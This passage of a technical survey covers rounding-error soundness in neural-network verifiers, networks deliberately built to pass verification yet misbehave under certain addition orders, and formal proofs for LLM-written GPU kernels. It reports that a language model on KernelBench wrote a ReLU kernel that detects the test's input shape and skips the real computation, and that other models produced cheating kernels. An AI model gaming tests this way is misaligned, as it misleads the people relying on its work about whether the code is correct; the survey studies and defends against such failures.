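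JET gave no wrong answers, but it reached an answer for only two of the nine networks within five minutes. Both answers were counterexamples, so the test does not show that JET can prove a network safe in reasonable time. Because JET bounds the real-valued network, its proofs would not automatically hold for a deployed program.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, isolates rounding errors in the deployed network by testing a formally verified certifier, built by Tobler and colleagues, that computes with exact fractions and so does no rounding. Murray searched for false certificates by starting from a test image, crossing the decision boundary, and then narrowing in on the boundary from both sides. The search found them for float32 networks trained on handwritten digits, clothing and small photographs. These certificates permitted only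 tiny changes to the image, with a total size between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶.

Murray then searched at the sizes that people normally use for these networks, from 0.141 to 0.3. This time the search started from unaltered test images, and every pixel of the changed image had to be a whole number from 0 to 255. It found no false certificate for any of the three networks, though it could have missed some. The result makes sense because rounding errors in these networks are very small and most test images pass the check by a comfortable margin.

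### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give names to the two guarantees that a verifier might offer. Let f be the real-valued network, arranged so that f(x) ≥ 0 means that the answer is acceptable. A verifier is theoretically sound if its certificates are always correct about f:

f(x) ≥ 0 for every x in D

Let E be the deployment environment, which includes the number format, hardware, software and order of operations. Write r(x, E) for the set of all outputs that the program could produce for x in that environment. The set can have several members, since the order of addition may vary between runs. A verifier is practically sound if its certificates guarantee

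z ≥ 0 for every z in r(x, E) and every representable x in D

Interval arithmetic with outward rounding is theoretically sound, but Szász and colleagues prove that it is not practically sound in general. A counterexample is the float32 sum of 1, 1 and 2^24, which depends on the order of addition. A verifier that adds the ones first makes no rounding error and gets the interval [2^24 + 2, 2^24 + 2]. A program that starts with 2^24 loses each 1 to rounding and returns 2^24, which is outside that interval.

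More elaborate verifiers track how a network's values depend on its inputs, which usually gives tighter bounds. A sum of constants has no such dependencies, and these methods either reduce to ordinary intervals or give slightly wider ones. Szász and colleagues show that the wider intervals can also miss possible results.

### Networks built to exploit rounding

Szász and colleagues then built networks that behave differently in different environments. They started with an MNIST classifier and added a neuron that computes the same sum for every image. Depending on the result, the network either works normally or shifts each digit's score to the next digit, which reduces its accuracy from 98.11% to 0.11%.

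The sums use a number ω, the point above which a format can no longer represent every whole number. It is 2^24 in float32 and 2^53 in the 64-bit format. The tests covered eight verifiers in ten configurations. For the networks that react to order, there were also eight deployment environments, which combined two software libraries, a CPU or GPU, and batches of one or ten images:

| Network | Fixed sum | Exact value | Where the network misbehaved | Configurations that missed it |
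|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 | 1 | In float32 | 10 of 10 |
| Order1 | Four times ω/4, then 1, then four times −ω/4, all repeated 15 times | 15 | 5 of 8 environments | 0 of 10 |
| Order2 | 512 copies of 1/256, then ω − ω | 2 | 1 of 8 environments | 6 of 10 |
| Order3 | 512 ones, then ω − ω | 512 | 0 of 8 environments | 10 of 10 |

The precision test ran the 32-bit version of β-CROWN on a reversed network that misbehaves in 64-bit arithmetic. The network also misbehaves in exact arithmetic, so the verifier's result was wrong even for the real-valued network.

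A small change in deployment can greatly affect Order1's accuracy. With PyTorch on the same graphics card, it was 0.11% when the network processed one image at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten. But Order1 does not test the difference between the two kinds of soundness, because its exact sum of 15 also triggers the bad behaviour. Any theoretically sound verifier should detect that behaviour, and all of them did.

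Order2 and the float32 precision network are better evidence because their real-valued versions behave normally, but their deployed versions failed in environments that Szász and colleagues ran. MIPVerify still certified 97 of the first 100 test images for each network, the same number as for the original classifier.

No tested environment triggered Order3. Szász and colleagues argue that verifiers should still detect it because developers can rarely list every order that a complex system might use. This is a reasonable demand for a network from an untrusted source, but a developer who controls the training and the hardware may not need such a strong guarantee.

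The added neurons have very large weights and ignore the image, so an inspection would easily find them. Murray's manipulation is harder to notice. It adds 10⁶ to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancels the effect with a bias in the output layer. Float32 numbers just above a million are 1/16 apart, so a hidden value of 3.14159 becomes 1,000,003.125 and loses most of its digits. Adding these large numbers in the output layer then causes further rounding errors.

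Over the reals, the additions almost exactly cancel. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. Murray found false certificates for 24 of them at the usual limit of 0.3. Similar changes to the clothing and photograph networks produced 204 and 370 false certificates. All three counts are lower bounds because the search may have missed others.

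Jia and Rinard also had to build a network to break a guarantee from CROWN, an incomplete verifier whose cautious bounds can fail to certify a robust image. CROWN certified 29 of their 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed ones. In the network they built, one neuron is exactly at its activation threshold, and a rival score is only 10⁻⁷. CROWN combines several layers into one before bounding them, whereas the program evaluates them separately and rounds differently. This difference in rounding produced counterexamples with all five implementations.

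### Covering every order of addition

A practically sound verifier could look for the orders of addition that give the smallest and largest results. It could not try every order, because there are more than 10^105 ways to add 64 numbers. Sorting the numbers first does not reliably find the right orders either. In float32, summing 2^24 and three copies of 1.25 gives 2^24 + 6 when the largest number is added first, but 2^24 + 4 when the small ones are. In other examples, largest-first order gives the smallest result.

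Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the extreme orders is NP-hard, which would mean that no efficient method exists unless P = NP. They cite a proof that a similar problem, finding the order with the smallest worst-case error, is NP-hard.

A verifier can be sound without computing the exact extremes, however, because the dot-product bound from the previous section covers every order and is easy to compute. For Order3, the sum has 514 terms whose absolute values add up to about 2ω, so the bound on the error is about 1,028. The exact value is 512, so the computed result lies between −516 and 1,540. Because this range includes 0, the value that triggers the bad behaviour, a verifier using the bound would not certify the network. The hardness argument is therefore more convincing against perfectly precise verification than against practical, sound verification.

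Murray's certifier uses such a bound. It takes the lead that the deployed network gives to its chosen label at image x and requires

lead at x > L · ε + E_x + E_ball

Here ε is the permitted size of a change, and L limits how fast the exact lead can fall as the image changes. E_x bounds the effect of rounding on the lead at x, and E_ball bounds it for every image within ε of x. Both are necessary because L applies only to the exact network. E_x relates the computed lead at x to the exact lead there, L bounds the exact lead at another image, and E_ball relates that exact lead to the computed one. The certifier also checks that nothing can overflow.

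Murray reports that this check rejects every false certificate from the experiments, takes milliseconds per image, and lowers certified accuracy only slightly, except on CIFAR10, where the loss is larger. Developers can recover most of that loss by measuring the network's rounding errors in a 64-bit run before deployment. The method has so far worked only on fairly small, dense networks, and in 16-bit floating point the error bounds become too large to certify anything useful.

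There is also a refinement gap, because Murray proved the theory in Rocq (the proof assistant formerly called Coq) but wrote the certifier as a separate, unverified Python program. The Rocq proof assumes that sums run from left to right, and extending it to other orders relies on a standard textbook result. The bound would not cover Winograd convolution, which computes different intermediate values instead of only reordering the sum.

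An arbitrary safety margin cannot replace a proved error bound. Jia and Rinard point out that verifying a network for changes up to 0.1 and claiming robustness only up to 0.09999 guarantees nothing, because the verifier's error could be larger than the difference. Requiring the top score to lead by a fixed minimum would not help either, because the network's creator could multiply the scores by any constant.

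### Fixed order and integer arithmetic

Another option is to make the deployed program predictable. Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic bounds a program's result if the verifier uses the same number format and order of addition as the program. At each step, the program rounds a value that lies between the interval's ends, so rounding the ends outward keeps the result inside the interval.

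A developer would have to discover the order and then keep it fixed. *TAO* (2025), a paper about checking neural-network computations without requiring identical results, describes *FPRev* as a tool that works out the order used by a given combination of software and hardware. Reproducible libraries can also enforce an order, but they are considerably slower and take considerable engineering effort. Developers would need to recheck a guarantee of this kind after changing the hardware, the library or even the batch size.

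Integer arithmetic avoids the problem because the order of addition does not affect the sum unless it overflows. Suppose the digit classifier used whole-number brightness values from 0 to 255 and whole-number weights from −128 to 127. A score would have 64 terms and could not exceed 64 × 255 × 128, or about 2.1 million, in magnitude. This fits in a 32-bit integer, and because it is below 2^24, float32 would also compute the score exactly in any order.

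Jia and Rinard describe a more general version in which inputs are multiples of a fixed step s₀ and weights are multiples of a fixed step s₁, so every exact sum is a multiple of s₀s₁. If the program's error is at most E and s₀s₁ is larger than 2E, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple of s₀s₁ recovers the exact result.

Rounding the weights changes the network, so any proof has to use the rounded weights. A network with several layers usually has to scale its integers down between layers, and the specification must state how it rounds them. Jia and Rinard noted in 2020 that researchers had studied robust training and verification much less for such networks than for real-valued ones. For a small network that a company can retrain, I still expect integer arithmetic to be easier to verify than floating-point sums whose order may change.

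### Numerical tolerance in competitions

This problem arose in 2025 at VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural-network verifiers. A tool earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for an incorrect one. If tools disagreed, the organizers ran the proposed counterexample through ONNX Runtime, a program that executes ONNX files. Kaulen and colleagues report that some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another.

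The organizers therefore published two sets of results. One required an actual violation on the evaluation machine, and the other also accepted counterexamples that missed by up to 10⁻⁶. The first four places stayed the same, but two tools, NNV and nnenum, swapped fifth and sixth place. In the regular track, the number of incorrect results changed considerably:

| Tool | Incorrect, no tolerance | Incorrect, tolerance of 10⁻⁶ |
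|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

For each tool, the number of accepted claims that a property holds fell by as much as the number of errors rose. The tolerance apparently turned these claims into errors by allowing counterexamples against them. SobolBox's large total is less surprising, because the tool samples inputs rather than proving that a property holds.

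The tolerance can also penalize a correct proof. If the smallest possible margin is 5 × 10⁻⁷, the property is true, but a claimed counterexample that misses by that amount would still count because the tolerance is 10⁻⁶. The same tolerance may also be far too small for a network with large rounding errors. In Murray's manipulated networks, the errors were about a million times larger than in the originals.

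## Proving that GPU kernels match their specification

The bounds on rounding error assume that the program adds the right numbers, in any order. GPU kernels do this addition on a graphics card, and a faulty kernel can skip part of an array or add the wrong entries. Researchers have begun to prove that individual kernels, mostly ones written by language models, meet their specifications.

### What a GPU kernel does

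Here is a kernel for ReLU in CUDA, Nvidia's extension of C++:

```cuda
__global__ void relu(const float* in, float* out, int n) {
  int i = threadIdx.x + blockDim.x * blockIdx.x;
  if (i < n) out[i] = in[i] < 0.0f ? 0.0f : in[i];
}
```

Many threads run this code in parallel, each with a different `i`. The program that launches the kernel groups the threads into blocks, and each thread works out its `i` from its block's number, the block size and its own position in the block. For 1,000 numbers and blocks of 256 threads, the program must launch four blocks. The test `i < n` keeps the 24 extra threads from writing past the end of the array. If the program launches only three blocks, no thread computes the last 232 outputs.

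A theorem about a computation graph concerns the function the graph denotes. A GPU kernel only reads and writes memory, so someone first has to define which function it computes. The kernel can also fail in ways that the graph cannot. A thread may access memory outside the array, or there may be a data race, in which two threads access the same location without coordination and at least one of them writes. For example, if two threads each add 1 to a total of 5, both may read 5 and write 6, so the total ends at 6 instead of 7.

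### What an agreement claim has to fix

TorchLean calls CUDA code through Lean's foreign-function interface, which connects Lean to routines written in C. The declaration for multiplying batches of matrices names a C routine and marks the Lean function as `opaque`, so no theorem can establish what the routine returns. The types also no longer include the matrices' shapes. Every matrix is a `Buffer`, and the caller passes its dimensions as ordinary numbers.

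George and colleagues therefore state the routine's agreement with an operator τ of the graph language as a separate claim, the contract mentioned earlier:

native_τ(x) ≈ ⟦τ⟧_Float32(x)

The sign ≈ can stand for identical bits or for agreement within a stated tolerance. The claim also has to fix several conditions:

| Condition | What can happen if it fails |
|---|---|
| Shape | The routine reads a 2 × 3 matrix as 3 × 2, since both have six entries |
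| Number format | The routine reads two 16-bit ones as a single float32 number, about 0.0078 |
| Layout | A matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) arrives with rows (1, 3) and (2, 4) |
| Device memory | The routine gets an address in the computer's main memory, which it may be unable to read |
| Aliasing | Input and output share memory, so the routine overwrites numbers it still needs |
| Rounding mode | 1 + 2^-24 becomes 1 + 2^-23 instead of 1 |
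| Reduction order | 2^24 + 1 + 1 becomes 2^24 instead of 2^24 + 2 |
| Determinism | Two runs on the same input return different sums |

Aliasing, where a routine's input and output share memory, can change the result. Suppose a routine should add to each entry the one before it, turning (1, 2, 3) into (1, 3, 5). If it writes its results over the input from left to right, the last step adds 3 to the new second entry, 3, instead of the original 2, and the routine returns (1, 3, 6).

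The number format used in a calculation can also differ from the label on the tensor. One PyTorch setting makes recent Nvidia cards multiply float32 matrices in TF32, as Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) explain in *KernelBench-Verified*. TF32 is a 19-bit format with 11 significant bits. For the digit classifier, rounding the weights and pixels to TF32 could change a score by about 0.06, roughly 250 times the float32 bound.

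### How wrong kernels pass tests

*KernelBench* (2025) is a benchmark in which language models write CUDA kernels for 250 PyTorch programs. The standard tests compare each kernel's output with PyTorch's on random inputs between 0 and 1.

Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 exploited this range. Its ReLU kernel checks whether the input has the shape used in the test, 4,096 × 393,216. If so, it returns the input unchanged, which is correct when no entry is negative. For any other shape, it runs a proper ReLU. In the test, the kernel ran 374 times faster than PyTorch, and trying other shapes would not have exposed the trick.

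The researchers then repeated the tests with inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. On 35 of the 250 problems, at least one of seven models wrote a kernel that passed the standard test but failed a new test. Some failures were honest mistakes. In a kernel that normalizes groups of values, GPT-5.5 computed the variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. This is correct over the real numbers, but rounding can make the result badly wrong. The numbers 4,095 and 4,097 have mean 4,096 and variance 1. In float32, the mean of their squares rounds to 4,096², so the formula gives 0. With the constant of 10⁻⁵ that PyTorch adds to the variance by default, the normalized values come out near −316 and 316 instead of −1 and 1.

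The new tests missed some errors too. Zhang and colleagues had two language models review the 453 kernels that had passed and were faster than PyTorch, and, after a manual check, counted four more that cheated. The tests also allow errors of about 10⁻³ and leave out any setting in which PyTorch's output contains NaN or infinity. Exhaustive testing is feasible for a ReLU, which has 2^32 possible float32 inputs, but not for a sum of two products, which has 2^128.

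### ProofWright and proofs over the integers

A proof can cover every input. *ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2025) combines the proof assistant Rocq with VerCors, a verifier for parallel programs that can check CUDA code against annotations.

VerCors rules out data races by tracking permissions. A thread needs a permission of 1 to write to a memory location and any positive fraction to read from it, and the permissions for one location cannot add up to more than 1. Two threads that could write to the same location at once would need a total of 2, so VerCors rejects the kernel. The annotations specify how the threads divide the permissions and which conditions the caller must meet, such as the length of each array.

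Language-model agents wrote the annotations for 100 kernels, one for each of the simplest KernelBench problems. VerCors proved 74 of the kernels free of data races and invalid memory accesses. For 14 of these, Chatterjee and colleagues also established that the kernel computes the right function. In all 14, each thread computes exactly one output.

The function's correctness proof began with a fixed program that translated the PyTorch code into Rocq. A language model wrote a second Rocq definition describing the kernel and proved the two definitions equal. The model then turned the result into a VerCors annotation, and VerCors checked the CUDA code against that annotation.

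Most of the Rocq definitions use integers or real numbers. For example, one proof shows that (x + |x|)/2 equals ReLU for every integer x. In float32 the equality fails for x = 2^127, because x + |x| overflows to infinity, while ReLU returns 2^127.

The language model's translations are another weak point. Chatterjee and colleagues print a ReLU kernel that computes x + |x|/2, and its annotation contains the same formula. For x = 2 this gives 3, whereas ReLU gives 2. VerCors would still accept the kernel, correctly, because it matches its annotation. The missing parentheses may be a misprint, and the researchers did compare the annotations with the Rocq definitions by hand. But if a reviewer overlooked an error of this kind, VerCors would not catch it.

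### Translating PyTorch and CUDA into Lean

Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026), in *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, address both problems. They prove equality over float32, and they use fixed programs for both translations into Lean. Their procedure has six steps:

1. PyTorch's `torch.fx` records the reference program as a graph. A fixed table converts its operations into TorchLean's, and Lean checks a proof that the graph denotes a prepared specification.
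2. A language-model agent, the Generator, writes a CUDA kernel with VerCors annotations.
3. A translator parses the kernel with the compiler clang and turns it into a sequential program in Velvet, a Lean library for verifying programs with loops and mutable arrays. Where CUDA threads wait for one another at a barrier, the translator splits the program into phases.
4. The tactic `loom_solve` breaks the required proof into smaller conditions and passes suitable ones to cvc5, an SMT solver. Such solvers decide automatically whether a logical formula, often with arithmetic in it, can be true.
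5. If this fails, the Generator can call a second agent, the Prover. It has 300 seconds to finish the proof in Lean, add lemmas that may help cvc5, or explain why the kernel is wrong.
6. VerCors separately checks the original CUDA kernel for memory safety and data races.

If either check fails, the Generator gets the feedback and tries again. It has five attempts per problem, not counting those where the translator cannot process the kernel.

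Write K for the sequential version of the kernel. The theorem has the form

K(x)ᵢ = spec(x)ᵢ for every position i and every input x that meets the preconditions

where both sides are float32 numbers. The preconditions cover matters such as array sizes and the number of threads. The right-hand side comes from the PyTorch program, so the Generator cannot make a wrong kernel pass by writing a matching specification, as could happen with the ReLU annotation above.

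This is exact refinement, with no allowance for rounding error, which is stricter than many applications need. The specification of a matrix product includes the order of addition. A kernel that adds in blocks can return slightly different numbers, and the theorem is then false even if the dot-product bound shows that the difference is harmless. Fast kernels usually reorder sums, but Browne and colleagues were not trying to produce fast ones.

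### Results for 30 problems

Browne and colleagues selected 30 KernelBench problems that their translators could handle and ran two language models once on each. The models were the faster-responding variants of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. The paper's tables shorten the GPT model's name to "GPT-5-fast", which could be mistaken for the older GPT-5.

| Family | Problems | Opus 5: equal | Opus 5: safe | Opus 5: both | GPT-5.6: equal | GPT-5.6: safe | GPT-5.6: both |
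|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementwise, such as ReLU | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 6 | 11 | 6 |
| Matrix product | 8 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Matrix product and further steps | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Reductions, such as softmax | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 30 | 30 | 23 | 22 | 18 | 23 | 11 |

A problem counts as "equal" if the equivalence proof succeeded in some attempt, and as "safe" if VerCors accepted the kernel in some attempt. It counts as "both" only if the same kernel passed both checks. For matrix products, GPT-5.6 Terra passed the equivalence check on all eight problems and the safety check on six, but passed both with the same kernel on only four. On the other two of those six, one kernel passed the equivalence check and a different one passed the safety check.

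The figure of 30 out of 30 therefore includes eight problems for which Opus 5 has a proof about a sequential program but no kernel that also passed the safety check. Its kernels for these eight problems may still be safe. In one attempt at a matrix product, Opus 5 wrote a safe kernel but left the array sizes out of its annotations. VerCors accepted the same code once Opus 5 added them.

Browne and colleagues write that both models passed the safety check on the same 23 problems. Each model did pass 23, but their counts differ by problem family, so they cannot have passed the same 23 problems.

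The gap between 22 and 11 on the same 30 problems is large, but it reflects both skill at writing kernels and skill at proving things about them. The lemma library starts empty for each problem, and in more than fifty runs an agent had to re-prove the same basic fact about writing to an array. Browne and colleagues attribute much of the gap on the more complex problems to the weaker model running out of time while proving such standard facts. There was only one run per model, so the results do not show how much the scores vary by chance.

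### Negative zero and NaN

Float32 has two zeros, +0 and −0, which compare as equal. In a problem that combines a matrix product, an addition and a ReLU, Opus 5 at first wrote a ReLU that replaces y with +0 only if y < 0. That test is false for y = −0, so the code returns −0 where the specification requires +0, and the equivalence check failed.

A test with a numerical tolerance would not detect this difference, but a later step could magnify it, since 1/(+0) is +∞ and 1/(−0) is −∞. However, the case may never arise in this kernel. If the running total starts at +0, ordinary float32 additions can't turn it into −0, because adding −0 to +0 gives +0, and so does adding a number to its exact opposite. The ReLU formula would then be wrong only for one input that it never receives. For Lean to accept the kernel, the proof would have needed an extra lemma about the sum.

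Opus 5 later tried the test y ≤ 0, which gives the right result for every input. The proof also failed for this version, because the automation could not connect the test to the specification's definition of a maximum. So a failed proof does not always mean the kernel has a bug. The version that passed returns y if y is positive or NaN, and +0 otherwise.

To avoid overflow, softmax subtracts the largest entry of a row before taking exponentials. In the softmax problem, GPT-5.6 Terra computed this maximum with CUDA's `fmaxf` function, which ignores a NaN if its other argument is a number. The specification's maximum returns NaN instead, so for the row (1, NaN, 2) the kernel gets 2 and the specification gives NaN. The equivalence check rejected the kernel in all five attempts.

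Browne and colleagues describe this as a genuine discrepancy. It does change the maximum, but it probably would not change the output of the softmax. With either maximum, the exponential of the second entry is NaN, so the sum of the exponentials is NaN, and dividing by it makes all three outputs NaN. Max-pooling returns the maximum itself, so there `fmaxf` would return 2 and could hide an earlier failure.

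These two cases show that the check is strict about inputs that tests usually omit, but they are weaker evidence that it prevents harmful errors. The check would also reject the fake ReLU and the unstable variance formula from KernelBench-Verified, which have much larger consequences.

### Exponentials as unknown functions

Lean couldn't use the fact that the exponential of NaN is NaN, because its logic contains no definition of the float32 exponential. Browne and colleagues represent `expf`, CUDA's exponential, by an opaque symbol and use the same symbol in the specification. For the sigmoid function, the theorem amounts to

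K_e(x)ᵢ = 1/(1 + e(−xᵢ)) for every function e from float32 to float32

where K_e is the sequential kernel with e in place of `expf`. The proof works because both sides apply e to the same number and then do the same arithmetic. It would hold even if e returned 3 for every input, so the theorem does not show that the kernel's result is close to the true sigmoid. That would require a separate bound on the error of the exponential.

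A proof that holds for every e cannot use laws such as eᵃ · eᵇ = eᵃ⁺ᵇ. Losing such laws matters less because they can fail in float32. For example, eˣ/(1 + eˣ) equals 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) over the real numbers. At x = 100, the float32 exponential overflows, so the first formula gives ∞/∞, which is NaN, while the second gives 1.

To apply the theorem to running code, one has to assume that PyTorch and the kernel use the same exponential:

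e_PyTorch(x) = e_CUDA(x) for every float32 number x

Neither has to be rounded correctly. The assumption holds if both programs run on the same device and call the same library routine, but it can fail if PyTorch runs on a CPU. CUDA also has a faster, less accurate exponential, `__expf`, which the translator represents with a different symbol. GPT-5.6 Terra used it in one kernel, and the proof failed until the model switched back to `expf`.

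### What users still have to trust

The proofs leave several steps in the trusted computing base:

| Step | Support for it | Error that remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch graph to TorchLean graph | Fixed translation table | The table gives an operation the wrong meaning |
| CUDA source to sequential program | Fixed translator | The translator misreads a CUDA construct |
| Sequential instead of parallel execution | VerCors, and an informal argument | The two tools assume different things about the launch |
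| Proof of equality | Lean kernel, and in part cvc5 | cvc5 wrongly reports that a condition holds |
| CUDA source to machine instructions | CUDA compiler | The compiler changes the arithmetic |

Both translators apply fixed rules that people can inspect, but those rules could still be wrong. The whole procedure ran without a graphics card, so a translation error could not have shown up as a wrong output on real hardware.

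The sequential program is used in place of the parallel one because, without data races, the order in which threads run between two barriers should not affect the result. VerCors checks for races, but no Lean theorem connects the outcome of that check to the sequential program. Lean and VerCors also have separate preconditions, and a kernel launch has to satisfy both sets. The translator generates the Lean preconditions, and the Generator writes the VerCors ones, with instructions to keep them as weak as possible.

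The role of cvc5 is less clear. Browne and colleagues write in their abstract that floating-point proofs are "always checked via the Lean kernel", but later write that they trust cvc5's results. The Lean kernel can check a proof that takes a solver's answer as a premise, but this does not verify the answer. The abstract's claim holds for the proofs that the Prover agent completes in Lean, which an axiom audit confirms use only the three standard axioms, but not for proofs that rely on cvc5. The sigmoid proofs may be among the latter, since `loom_solve` completed them automatically. An axiom audit of every final theorem could show which proofs depend on the solver, provided that Lean records the solver's answers as axioms. Browne and colleagues also mention Lean-SMT, a tool that turns solver results into proofs the Lean kernel can check.

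The compiler may be the most immediate problem for a claim of exact equality. By default, Nvidia's compiler fuses the multiplications and additions in a matrix product, which can change the last bits of a sum or its sign. An approximate theorem based on the dot-product bound would still hold after fusion. A developer can turn fusion off with `--fmad=false`. Another option, `--use_fast_math`, replaces `expf` with `__expf`, the same substitution that made a proof fail when it appeared in the source.

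## Checking certificates and testing agreement where proof stops

A kernel with an equality proof still goes through an unverified compiler, and many robustness results come from unverified solvers. These programs are hard to verify because they are large and change often. Developers can instead check each answer by having the solver produce a certificate that a small checker can confirm. They can also use differential testing, which means running a program and a trusted model on the same inputs and comparing the results.

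### Interval bounds for two neurons

Take a network with one input x between −1 and 2, two hidden neurons and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x)

h₂ = ReLU(−x)

y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose that y must stay below 2.5. Interval bound propagation evaluates the network on intervals instead of single numbers, as in the interval reading of TorchLean's graphs:

| Value | Interval |
|---|---|
| x | [−1, 2] |
| −x | [−2, 1] |
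| h₁ | [0, 2] |
| h₂ | [0, 1] |
| y | [0, 3] |

The last interval is correct but too wide to prove that y < 2.5, even though y is |x|, which is at most 2. The method adds the largest h₁ to the largest h₂, although the first occurs only at x = 2 and the second only at x = −1. Intervals don't record that both neurons depend on the same input, and the resulting bounds usually get looser with each layer.

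CROWN, a family of more precise methods, bounds each neuron by straight lines instead of constants. If the input z of a ReLU lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the line through the two end points lies above the ReLU:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

This gives h₁ ≤ 2(x + 1)/3 and h₂ ≤ (2 − x)/3. Adding them gives y ≤ (x + 4)/3, which is at most 2, so the property holds.

Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is a lower bound on the ReLU. The variant α-CROWN searches for the values of α that give the tightest final bound. A poor search gives a looser bound but never a false one, so there is no need to trust the search.

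### From an accepted certificate to a theorem

George and colleagues use this in TorchLean. An external solver produces the certificate, and a checker written in Lean recomputes what it needs. The theorem about the checker should have the form

checkCert(G, Φ, C) = true ⇒ Φ(⟦G⟧)

Here G is the graph, Φ is the property and C is the certificate. If the checker accepts, the property holds for the function that the graph denotes. A rejection does not settle whether the property holds, because the property may be true and the certificate too weak to prove it.

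For interval certificates, the checker goes through the nodes in order. It confirms that the shapes match the graph, recomputes each interval from the intervals of the parent nodes, and compares the result with the interval the solver reported. Finally, it checks that the output interval implies the property. For the network above, it can accept the bound [0, 3.5] on y, which is looser than the one it computes. It has to reject [0, 2.4], even though that bound is true, because the interval rules do not establish it.

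George and colleagues also describe a stricter comparison, in which the checker rounds both bounds to a fixed grid and requires them to match. This comparison can still pass a claimed bound that is too low. On a grid with steps of 0.001, a recomputed bound of 2.5004 and a claimed bound of 2.4996 both become 2.5. If the final step then used the claimed number, it would accept y < 2.5 without justification.

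A certificate can also split the inputs into regions. On [0, 2], the second neuron is always 0 and interval arithmetic gives y ≤ 2. On [−1, 0], the first neuron is always 0 and the bound is y ≤ 1. The checker must confirm that the regions cover all permitted inputs. If the second region were [−1, −0.1], both bounds would still be correct, but the certificate would prove nothing about x = −0.05.

George and colleagues' soundness proof for intervals also covers interval certificates. They have proved the CROWN rules for only some operators, and they describe certificate checking overall as checked with a proved core.

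### TorchLean's certified results

In the digits test from the first section, the checker certified 318 of 360 images. The other 42 are not necessarily vulnerable. George and colleagues' robustness theorem requires the lowest possible score of the correct digit to exceed the highest possible score of every other digit. Suppose a pixel has weight 0.5 for a 3 and 0.4 for an 8. Bounding the two scores separately allows this pixel to reduce the margin by 0.02 × (0.5 + 0.4), or 0.018. Bounding their difference directly, as in the first section's margin formula, allows only 0.02 × (0.5 − 0.4), or 0.002. If the checker used separate bounds, one that bounded the difference directly might certify more of the same images.

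The second test used 30 problems from a competition benchmark, MNIST-FC, with fully connected networks for handwritten digits:

| Where the bounds were computed | Method | Properties shown safe, of 30 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | Intervals | 0 | 6.05 s |
| Lean | CROWN | 6 | 22.60 s |
| Lean | CROWN with imported α values | 6 | 14.21 s |
| External solver, CPU | α-CROWN | 13 | 8.39 s |
| External solver, GPU | α-CROWN | 13 | 7.67 s |

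The zero in the first row shows how much precision plain intervals lose in these networks. The external solver reports at least seven properties that Lean did not confirm. These properties may well hold, but George and colleagues do not count them as TorchLean results until Lean has replayed the solver's data. Importing the α values saved time but did not let Lean confirm any more properties. George and colleagues suggest that closing the gap would take more of the solver's data, such as tighter bounds for the hidden layers or a division into regions.

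### What "Lean-verified" means for these results

George and colleagues call the three Lean rows "Lean-verified". In these runs, a Lean program read the JSON file from the Python script described earlier, computed the bounds with `Float`, Lean's 64-bit floating-point type, and returned "safe" or "unknown".

The Lean kernel therefore did not check proofs of the six properties. A compiled program did the arithmetic on the processor, with ordinary rounding. In the version of Lean that George and colleagues describe, `Float` had no definition in the logic, so no theorem could have covered these calculations. Their appendix uses more careful terms. There, "proved" means a Lean theorem and "checked" means that a program written in Lean validated some data, so the six properties count as checked.

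The difference affects what a reader has to trust:

| Kind of result | What the reader has to trust |
|---|---|
| The Lean kernel checked a proof about this network | The definitions and the Lean kernel |
| A proved checker ran as compiled code with exact fractions | Also the Lean compiler and the C compiler |
| The checker ran in native floating point, rounding outwards | Also the processor's arithmetic |
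| The checker ran in native floating point with ordinary rounding | Also that no rounding error changed the answer |

The MNIST-FC results belong in the last row. The digits checker averaged 0.032 milliseconds per image, which suggests that it also ran as compiled code.

Rounding probably didn't change the MNIST-FC answers. The worst-case error bound for Koonce's float32 digit network is 5,100, but it would shrink to about 10⁻⁵ in 64-bit arithmetic. For a network of similar size, only a property that passed by less than that would be in doubt. Printing the margin beside each "safe" result would let readers judge this.

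A mistake in the Python script could have larger effects. The benchmark's property files describe unsafe outputs, and the checker tries to show that none of them can occur. If a file listed two unsafe conditions and the script exported only one, Lean could correctly rule out that one and report the network as safe even though the other could still occur.

### Proofs from Marabou

Marabou is a neural-network verifier that can produce a proof of its answers. It checks whether any permitted input leads to an unsafe output. If it finds such an input, that input is the evidence, since anyone can run the network on it. Showing that no such input exists requires a proof that covers every permitted input.

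For the two-neuron network, the question is whether y ≥ 2.5 is possible. Marabou splits each ReLU into two cases, in which its input is either passed on or replaced by 0. In the case where h₁ = x and h₂ = 0, the network's equations include

y − h₁ − h₂ = 0

h₁ − x = 0

The certificate for this case is a pair of multipliers, (1, 1). The checker multiplies each equation by its number and adds them up:

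y − h₂ − x = 0

This is impossible, because y is at least 2.5, h₂ is 0 and x is at most 2, so the left side is at least 0.5. By Farkas' lemma, suitable multipliers exist whenever such a set of linear constraints has no solution. The full proof is a tree of cases with one list of multipliers at each leaf.

Lean's tactic for linear inequalities uses the same method:

```lean
example (x h₁ h₂ y : ℝ) (hx : x ≤ 2) (a₁ : h₁ = x)
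    (a₂ : h₂ = 0) (hy : y = h₁ + h₂) : y < 5/2 := by
  linarith
```

The tactic `linarith` searches for the multipliers, and the Lean kernel checks the proof built from them. This gives the strongest kind of result in the table above, though only for one case of a tiny network.

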